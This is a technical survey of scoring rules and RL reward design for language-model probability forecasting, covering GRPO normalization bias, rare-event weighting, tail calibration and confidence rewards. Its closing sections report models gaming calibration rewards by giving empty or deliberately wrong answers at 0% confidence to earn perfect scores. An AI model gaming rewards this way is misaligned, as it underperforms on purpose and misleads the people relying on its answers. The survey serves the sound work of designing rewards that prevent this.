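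### How group normalization turns a proper score into an improper one

Training can favour events or non-events even when the score treats them fairly. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which distorts the probabilities as well as the abstention thresholds.

Consider a group of two reports, 0% and 3%, on an event with a 3% chance.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier reward with only the mean subtracted | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
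|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 97% | 0% leads by 0.0009 | 0% leads by 2 |
| Event | 3% | 3% leads by 0.0591 | 3% leads by 2 |
| Average | | 3% leads by 0.0009 | 0% leads by 1.88 |

The division preserves only which report scored better. The lower report scores better whenever the event does not happen, so when the event's chance is below 50%, training favours the lower report, however inaccurate it is.

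Larger groups retain some information about the size of the lead, but the distortion remains. Bereket and Leskovec show that in a large group the division acts approximately like a pair of outcome weights. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ when it does not, the weights are 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and the odds formula applies with

w₁/w₀ = σ₀/σ₁.

For the first section's forecasts of 0%, 3%, 5% and 20%, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.138 if the event happens and 0.017 if it does not. Events therefore count about an eighth as much as they should. With that weighting, a forecaster who believes the probability is 3% does best by reporting 0.38%.

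The effect gets worse as the reports become more similar. Under a proper score, a forecaster with belief r cannot gain by moving its report slightly away from r. The reward's slope if the event happens, multiplied by r, must therefore cancel its slope if the event does not happen, multiplied by 1 − r. If all the reports are close to r, their rewards vary in proportion to these slopes, so σ₀/σ₁ is about r/(1 − r). Training then favours a report whose odds are the belief's odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. For a belief of 3%:

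| Current reports are close to | Training favours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.77% |
| 3% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.03% |

Training first moves the model toward the correct answer, then past it. For every belief below 50%, the favoured report is lower than the current one, so the reports keep falling. Replacing the Brier score with the log score or a tail-weighted score does not help, because the slopes of every smooth proper score have the same ratio.

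The division also removes weights that a developer chose on purpose, just as it removes the size of an abstention penalty. Ye and colleagues point out that a constant factor on all the rewards for one outcome cancels. A tenfold weight on missed events therefore has practically no effect, and neither does a double weight meant to make up for unscored events. Leaving events unscored still biases the model, because it changes how often the model sees each outcome.

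#### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model could report anything from 1% to 99%, and its reward was the log score. With the division, it learned to report 1% for every category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, close to what the formula predicts for true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the division, the error was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a report falls.

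They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't use this division, had errors of 0.038 and 0.040. Because the researchers had balanced the dataset so that half the answers were "yes", the result provides little evidence about how fast rare-event forecasts collapse.

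In the closest test on world events, Ye and colleagues trained the same forecasting agent with and without the division and compared the two versions' Brier scores (on a scale from 0 to 2) on 797 forecasting tasks.

| Reward in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unusable forecasts out of 3,188, with and without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 |
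| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made it worse. In the runs with the Brier reward, about half of the gap came from unusable outputs, which each received the worst possible score of 2. The runs with the log reward had few unusable outputs in either version and still had a gap of 0.092, so they are better evidence that the division harms the probabilities. On forecasts that were usable in both versions, the share of correct top answers did not differ significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, with the model reporting probabilities that were too extreme.

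With more than two possible outcomes, the division does not always cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that it makes a forecast more extreme if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, but in other cases it can flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found similarly irregular effects in a different task, where a bonus rewarded varied answers. The division moved the point at which training settled by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect did not steadily grow or shrink with group size, so a larger group is not a dependable fix.

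#### GRPO and ReMax on Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues counted how many forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale. With standard GRPO, 39.3% did, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When they removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%. In a later run with 100,000 questions and the penalties for faulty text described earlier, the share was 13.1%, and many forecasts that had been close to zero were higher.

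The drop from 39.3% to 7.9% is what the theory predicts. The 13.1% figure is harder to interpret, because that run changed both the safeguards and the amount of data, and Turtel and colleagues do not state which algorithm produced it. A lower share is not always better, because many events on Polymarket are very unlikely, and a model that never reports less than 10% overstates their probabilities.

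They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, the ReMax model had the best Brier score, 0.199, and the best calibration error, 0.067. On the larger dataset, an average of seven ReMax forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, while GRPO without the division had 0.192 and 0.054. Averaging usually improves the Brier score, and ReMax used twice the learning rate, so these results give little reason to prefer ReMax to GRPO without the division.

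Removing the division makes training more sensitive to unusually large rewards. Turtel and colleagues consider this manageable with the Brier score, because no single reward can be worse than −1. Removing the division also doesn't address other causes of extreme forecasts. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can drift towards 0% and 100% if it trains on the same outcomes too many times, and they suggest stopping early to prevent this.

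## How strongly scoring rules reward accuracy about rare events

A model trained on a strictly proper score gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes on every question. But the reward for getting a small probability right can be tiny compared with the rewards on uncertain questions, so the model may never learn from it. The size of that reward depends on which proper score the developer chooses, and whether the model can learn from it also depends on how many rare events the training data contain.

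### Weight functions

The Brier score adds up the losses of users who take precautions at different thresholds, and it counts every threshold equally. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, Schervish showed in 1989 that practically every proper score for yes/no questions is a sum of this kind. The scores differ only in the weight w(t) that they put on threshold t. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for the two common scores:

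- Brier: w(t) = 2
- Log: w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t))

The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%.

The weight function sets the price of every error. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports r. A user whose threshold lies outside the range between p and r makes the same decision either way. A user whose threshold t lies inside it makes the wrong decision, at an average cost of |p − t|. The misreport therefore adds

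∫ |p − t| w(t) dt

to the expected loss, where the integral runs over the thresholds between r and p. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves the general result. The weight is also the curvature of G, the expected score of a truthful report, as *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows. Under the Brier score G bends equally everywhere, while under the log score it bends more and more sharply towards 0% and 100%.

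| Belief | Report | Added Brier loss | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 50% | 41.7% | 0.0069 | 0.0140 |

The first two reports are both wrong by 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes them equally, although the first understates an insurer's expected loss tenfold and the second hardly changes it. Under the log score, the penalty for the first error is 87 times the penalty for the second, and about the same as for reporting 41.7% instead of 50%. The Brier score's small penalty for errors near zero is also why a small participation cost so soon stops forecasters from reporting disagreements about rare events.

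If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of one in 400, because zero is off by 0.001 and one in 400 is off by 0.0015. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, calls the forecast of zero a failure and the forecast of one in 400 a reasonable attempt. Because of cases like this, Jewson argues that forecasters should stop using the Brier score and recommends the log score instead.

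The honest forecast of one in 1,000 scores better than both under either rule, so the objection applies only when comparing two wrong forecasts. Which of those is better depends on the user's threshold for taking precautions. The forecast of zero misleads someone whose threshold is 0.05%, and the forecast of one in 400 misleads someone whose threshold is 0.2%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a description of the log score as a value judgment that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". A developer who knows users' thresholds can choose the score's weights to match, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes for models of medical risk.

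### Coin flips against rare events

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how the Brier score's flat weight affects a ranking. A test has 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare-event question perfectly but reports 50% on all the others. Another reports 5% on every rare-event question and has some skill on the others, which improves its Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.15.

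The first forecaster averages 0.125 and the second about 0.099, so the second clearly wins. The first forecaster's predictions of the rare events are perfect, but this improves its score by only 0.0475 per question.

The log score narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the second forecaster gets its 0.15 by reporting 82% or 18% on the coin flips, its average log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the first. A developer who wants skill on rare events to determine the ranking has to score those questions separately or give them more weight before anyone knows the outcomes.

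Calibration can rank a less-informed forecaster above a better-informed one. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope. One does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. It looks miscalibrated, because 20% of its 10% forecasts came true and none of its 0.5% forecasts did. But it beats the uniform forecaster by 14% on the Brier score and by 43% on the log score.

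### Five proper scores as training rewards

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tests whether the choice of proper score matters in training. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, five times from the same starting point and changed only the reward. They trained it on 7,076 yes/no questions built from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and tested it on another 965. A typical question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The prompt included summaries of news articles from before the forecast date.

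Each run took 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. The algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, and it included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

The five rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. A beta score's weight at probability t is proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1), so a developer can move its peak by choosing α and β. The table shows each score's weight as a multiple of its weight at 50%.

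| Score | Weight at 10% | Weight at 1% | Weight at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 25 | 250 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | under a billionth | under a billionth |

The researchers included Beta(2,8) because it emphasizes low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero at 0%. When the two rules have the same total weight, Beta(2,8) puts less weight than the Brier score on every threshold below about 1.5%. Reporting 0.1% when the forecaster believes 1% then worsens the expected score by 0.000011 under Beta(2,8), compared with 0.000041 under the Brier score. Choosing Beta(2,8) over the Brier score to protect forecasts of 1% would therefore weaken the incentive to get them right.

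The researchers sampled five answers to each test question and scored all of them. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
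| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Beta(8,8), which gives almost no reward for accuracy near 0% and 100%, helped least, and the model trained on it wrote the longest answers. The other four rewards led to Brier scores within 0.0032 of one another.

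Differences that small could come from chance, so the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. The order reversed, with the log-trained models averaging a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662, but single runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.0047. The log reward's advantage in calibration held up somewhat better, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was worse than the best Brier run. The ranking also depends on how many answers per question are counted. With only one, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error.

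The researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. The Brier reward added more information, while the log reward reduced bias and noise more, and this difference held when the seeds changed. It is consistent with another of their results, in which the Brier-trained model led on both the Brier and log scores when they took the median of five answers, since averaging removes noise but cannot add information.

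The study covers one model, one dataset and one set of training settings, which the researchers did not tune for each reward. It also provides very little evidence about rare events, because 28.5% of the events in the test set happened and the calibration measure puts every forecast below 10% into a single bin. A model could report 0.1% for every 2% risk with no visible effect on these results.

### Clipped reports

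The researchers also clipped the forecasts before computing rewards, raising any below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering any above 99.9% to 99.9%. This limits the worst log reward to −6.9. Without clipping, the reward could fall to minus infinity and disrupt training.

Clipping also removes any reason to distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%. Both reports enter the formula as 0.1%, as does a report of zero, so all three earn the same reward whether or not the event happens. The model's reports below 0.1% will therefore depend on the original model's tendencies and on what it learned in training about larger probabilities. Ye and colleagues' floor differs because it applies only when the event happens, which makes zero the best report.

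Under an unclipped log score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance would lose an expected 0.0036 nats by reporting 0.001% instead, while one who believes the chance is 0.001% would lose an expected 0.0009 nats by reporting 0.1%.

A developer could lower the limit to one in a million. That would restore the incentive for accuracy down to that level and only double the worst log reward, to −13.8. But the model would still have almost nothing to learn from. Even if all 7,076 training questions were about events with a 0.001% chance, there would be only a 7% chance that any of them happened.

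### More capable models and worse upper tails

A forecast of a quantity, such as next month's measles cases, includes a small probability for each very high value. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models forecast some quantities worse than less capable models did, and that the usual yes/no scores did not show this.

The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave five percentiles for a future value, from the 10th to the 90th. They scored the forecasts with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, and compared the results with each model's rank on a general index of capability. In the correlations below, a positive number means more capable models forecast better.

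| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
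| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

Accelerating growth that may break off seems to cause the reversal. In the simulated epidemics, infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission, and the models saw only the first 60 days of growth. The more capable models extended the curve more aggressively, so their 90th percentiles rose far above the eventual outcome while their 10th percentiles stayed put. The linear series had the same kind of sudden drop but no acceleration, and more capable models did better on them. (An appendix describes that correlation as null, but neither version shows a reversal.)

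Influenza was the exception among the diseases. Capability correlated weakly and positively with accuracy on modern US data (+0.14) and on historical epidemics (+0.22), but neither correlation was significant. Merrill and colleagues had named accelerating growth as the cause before they tested either disease, and influenza grows less explosively than measles. The historical test covered only seven models, so it supports this explanation only weakly.

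#### Telling the models what they are forecasting

The models first received unlabelled numbers. Naming the country and the start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject also reduced the problem for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, but it made no difference for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend might not continue helped only with house prices.

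The models correctly identified the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so ignorance does not explain their failure to forecast it. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

#### Why a single threshold hides the error

Suppose an outbreak ends with 100 cases. One forecaster gave a 90% chance to 100 cases and a 10% chance to 1,000. Another gave a 90% chance to 100 cases and a 10% chance to 10,000. Both gave a 10% chance to more than 500 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. The first forecaster's CRPS is 9, and the second's is 99.

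The same pattern appeared in the strategy game, where Merrill and colleagues converted the models' percentiles into probabilities of exceeding the typical outcome and computed Brier scores. More capable models did better on these scores (correlation +0.50) but worse on the CRPS of the same forecasts (−0.51). For measles, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The more capable models' worse CRPS therefore seems to come from values higher than almost all actual outcomes. A benchmark of yes/no questions would detect the problem only if it included questions about such values.

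A 90th percentile should exceed the outcome nine times out of ten. On measles at 16 weeks, the average model's did so only 21% of the time, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. Most of the 90th percentiles were therefore too low, so these results do not mean that the more capable models' upper tails were too high in general. A smaller number of very large overshoots probably dominated the average loss. The more capable models were better for a user who wants to know how often a limit will hold, but worse for one whose losses are proportional to the size of the error.

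Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had stopped abruptly, so those results do not show how often models fail in this way. The measles data avoid this problem because they cover 1,339 state-level seasons from 1928 to 1962 that were not selected for severity. A comparison within one model family supports the idea that capability plays a role. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 made errors at least ten times larger than the base version's on 41% of the epidemic series at 70 billion parameters, and on 63% at 405 billion.

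### Training for tail calibration

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable about extremes. Forecasts of a quantity are tail calibrated above some high value if outcomes exceed that value as often as the forecasts imply on average, and if the forecasts give the right distribution for how far those outcomes exceed it. Only the first condition applies to a yes/no forecaster. For example, the average of its forecasts below 2% should equal the share of those events that happen.

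Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to improve forecasts of extreme events by changing the training loss. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and counted anything above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. They trained three kinds of statistical model on the CRPS, adding to the loss either a penalty for tail miscalibration across the training set or the threshold-weighted CRPS, which in this setting gave high wind speeds six times the normal weight. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers mean worse performance.

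| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Simple linear model | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
| Generative model | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

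The weighted score looks like the safer choice, since it improved tail calibration by almost half in every model with little loss elsewhere. The linear model's overall calibration worsened by 187%, but it was good to begin with, and in absolute terms the loss was smaller than the gain in tail calibration. Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty based only on how severe extremes were, not how often they occurred, and it made the forecasts much worse on every other measure.

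They trained the neural network 100 times with different random seeds. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were well calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. A developer who picks a model by its average score therefore leaves its tail behaviour to chance. Both added terms reduced this variation.

Nobody seems to have tried the tail penalty on a language model that forecasts events, and a shortage of data would make it difficult. The wind-speed training period has up to 79,000 forecasts, about 2,000 of them for extreme winds. In a training step with 32 questions about 1% risks, the chance that at least one event happens is only 28%, so a penalty computed at each step would be mostly noise. A developer could instead compute the penalty over thousands of past forecasts, or use a proper score with more weight on low thresholds, which doesn't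 require pooling forecasts.

### Scores for very small probabilities

Raising the weight near zero also changes which direction of error costs more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the weight

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

A larger α puts more weight on small probabilities, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier research on rare model outputs used. α = 1 matches the log score near zero. The table compares two wrong estimates of a very small probability, one ten times too high and one ten times too low.

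| α | Equivalent score near zero | Cost of the high estimate divided by cost of the low one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 100 |
| 1 | Log | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 0.21 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster loses a hundredth as much for understating a 0.1% risk tenfold as for overstating it tenfold. The log score also penalises the underestimate less. Both scores are strictly proper, so an honest report gets the best expected score, but when a developer uses them to compare two imperfect models, the one that understates small risks has the advantage.

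Parulekar and Liu found that the choice of α can change which method scores best. They estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method tended to overestimate, while their own was less biased but its estimates varied more. With α = 1.5, their method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, the method that overestimated scored best. Two other methods often returned exactly zero, which the Itakura–Saito loss cannot score without an adjustment.

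They could compute these losses because they knew the correct probabilities from about four billion random samples per distribution. Forecasters of world events have only one outcome per question. With α = 2 and no ε, a model that reported 0.001% would lose about 100,000 points if the event happened, compared with 11.5 under the log score. One such event could outweigh everything else in training.

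Parulekar and Liu also weight each case by a power of its true probability, so that a tenfold error counts about equally whether that probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. This weighting is harmless when the true probability is known. If a developer used the model's reported probability instead, the scoring rule would become improper, because the model could change the weight by changing its report.

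### What no score can detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that forecasts of quantities have certain tail features that no proper score can assess, such as the highest possible value and the rate at which probabilities shrink as values grow.

Suppose the correct forecast G says that an epidemic cannot kill more than a million people. A second forecast F allows any number of deaths. Now mix them, with a share λ of F and 1 − λ of G. The mixture allows any number of deaths however small λ is, so its highest possible value is completely wrong. But its expected loss exceeds that of G by at most

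λ/(1 − λ) × (the loss from forecasting G when F is true, minus the loss from forecasting F).

When λ is one in a million, the difference is at most about a millionth of the amount in brackets, and a smaller λ can make it arbitrarily small. Putting extra weight on the tail does not help, because the proof requires only that the scoring rule be proper.

The theorem concerns the extreme end of a distribution, beyond any fixed value. A proper score can still reward the right probability for a specific event, such as more than a million deaths. For such events, the obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that forecasts with nearly equal scores can have very different tails, and that rare events can require large samples even under a suitable score.

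### How many questions a small probability needs

Suppose a forecaster reports 0.1% on many independent questions and none of the events happens. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no events in n questions would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence therefore takes about that many questions with no events.

| Rate to rule out | Questions needed, with no events |
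|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimum numbers. If the true rate is 0.05%, there is a 22% chance that 2,995 questions will produce no events, and after one event the number needed rises to about 4,740. The test set in the five-reward experiment had 965 questions. Even if all of them had been about rare events and none of those events had happened, the true rate could have been as high as 0.31%.

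Using a score with more weight near zero does not greatly reduce the number of questions needed to compare models on rare events. Suppose events happen 1% of the time, and a developer wants to distinguish a model that reports 1% from one that reports 0.1%. The average difference between their scores is 174 times as large under the log score as under the Brier score, but the standard deviation of that difference is also 128 times as large. The expected difference therefore reaches two standard errors after about 1,070 questions under the log score and 1,960 under the Brier score, a reduction of about 45%.

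The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If 3,000 questions are about whether different companies will go bankrupt this year, a recession could affect all of the companies, so their survival in a good year is weak evidence about their risk in a recession. Questions spread over many years and subjects provide stronger evidence, but they take longer to collect.

Wrongly resolved questions also limit how accurately a model learns to forecast rare events. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved, and they show that such errors can reward forecasters for keeping their reports away from 0% and 100%. If 1% of questions resolve the wrong way at random, an event with a 0.1% chance resolves "yes" 1.1% of the time, and a model trained on those resolutions learns to report 1.1%. Of 3,000 questions about events that never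 happen, about 30 would resolve "yes". Developers can fix most of these errors with little work by checking every "yes" by hand. The remaining errors are real events recorded as "no", which would lower a rate of 0.1% only to 0.099%.

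## Training the probability apart from the decision to answer

A model can learn about small probabilities only from questions on which it states a probability. Developers can require one on every training question, score it with a proper scoring rule, and decide only afterwards which forecasts to show or use. Because the model can't abstain during training, a reward for abstaining can't distort that training.

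A developer who wants to publish only forecasts with an expected Brier score below 0.16 can use a line of ordinary code to hide every report from 20% to 80%. Changing the limit later changes which forecasts readers see, but not the probabilities. The published set can still mislead readers, as in the 1,000-question example, but the developer has the hidden forecasts and can publish their average.

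### RLCR: scoring an answer and its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this approach RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

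Y − (q − Y)².

Chandak and colleagues use this reward for open-ended forecasting questions, so the model again does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating that answer's true chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 1,000 test questions with both paragraphs present, and the average Brier score on six other tests.

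| Reward in training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Brier score on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Calibration only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Calibration only, training just the analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

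The abstention reward sets an answer threshold of 50%. To compare the model trained with this reward to the others, the researchers told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence. This is a hard test for a model that wasn't rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. But the test reflects a practical difference between the methods, because abstention training doesn't give the developer a usable probability.

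RLCR mainly removed overconfidence. Stating 62.1% on every question would have scored 0.235, so RLCR's score of 0.21 shows only a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the six other tests, its calibration error was still 0.21. When it gave several conflicting answers to a question from those tests, their confidences often added up to more than 100%.

A developer can also train a second model to judge the first one's answers. On the main test, such a judge had a Brier score of 0.22 and a calibration error of 0.07, almost as good as RLCR. On mathematics, it had a better Brier score than plain RLCR (0.15 against 0.17). It did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tests, and it requires running two large models. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing proper-score training with a separate calibrator of this kind, using the same data and the same amount of computation. Otherwise, researchers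 may credit the training with fixing a distortion that a simpler correction could have removed.

### Why a mandatory report keeps a useful gradient

When a model may abstain, its reward gradient shrinks with its chance of answering, which is how training can end in silence. Che and colleagues avoid this by making the report mandatory. If the model reports r for something with probability p, the slope of its expected Brier reward is

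2(p − r),

which is zero only when the report is correct. A model that reports 0% for events with a 20% chance always has a slope of 0.4 pushing the report upwards.

A penalty for moving away from the original model also has a limited effect on a mandatory report. If the penalty is β/2 times the squared distance from the original report r₀, the best report is

p + β(r₀ − p)/(2 + β).

With β = 0.05, a model that originally reported 10% and now believes 1% does best by reporting 1.2%. This overstates the risk by about a fifth, but the report doesn't collapse.

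Che and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. When the simulated model had a strong signal of which questions it could answer, the best policy answered 46.9% of them. The model trained to abstain answered none, while the model trained to report its confidence, with a threshold applied afterwards, answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

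Training has to score every report, including those below the threshold. When Che and colleagues gave all reports below the threshold the same score, the learned confidence rose to the threshold, and the results were never better than with full scoring. A developer that scores only the forecasts it intends to publish risks the same problem.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the reported probability smoothly, but a language model writes that probability as text. If all eight answers in a group give 0%, they earn the same reward, so subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the model nothing to learn from, even if the event has a 3% chance. Developers can watch for this by tracking how many groups contain only one distinct probability.

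### How much a correct answer has to count

In the third row of the RLCR table, the model chose its own answers and was rewarded only for calibration. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Because these answers were always wrong, its Brier score was perfect.

Che and colleagues analyse the reward

αY + 1 − (Y − q)²,

where α is the weight on correctness. An honest answer with a probability p of being correct earns on average

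1 + (α − 1)p + p².

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence always earns 1. The table compares this with giving the model's best answer when that answer has a 30% chance of being correct.

| Weight on correctness | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1 |

A weight of 1, which RLCR uses, is just enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile. But if a model has already learned to report 0% confidence, it gets a reward of 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reward provides no immediate incentive to improve the answer. With any weight above 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one with the same confidence.

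Che and colleagues used a weight of 2 and the same mixture of questions to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped answering under the abstention reward. They applied the threshold only after training. In three runs, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

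These results support the mandatory report, but a small linear layer read the models' confidence from their internal state when they had seen only the question, rather than the models stating it in words. At the start, this reading was above the threshold for only 47% of the easy questions, although the model's answers to them were right more than 90% of the time.

#### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

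*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models exploit a calibration term that is too strong. It proves that a proper confidence reward gives no incentive to fail as long as, even at confidence near 0%, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on questions like those in the RLCR experiment, some of which lack paragraphs needed to answer them.

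| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus the log score divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With twice the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the full log score, the threshold is about 65%. The accuracy losses fit this pattern. The log score reduced accuracy more, and hard questions lost the largest share of their accuracy. Dividing the log score by 5.3 removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose for a model that never reports a confidence below 1/203, or about 0.5%.

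Other results depend on the model and the data. Damani and colleagues added the full log score to correctness in the same way, but their larger model reached 59.5% accuracy, close to the 62.1% it reached with the Brier score. In an artificial task, however, the model trained with the log score collapsed, nearly always giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The task was to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing up to five draws.

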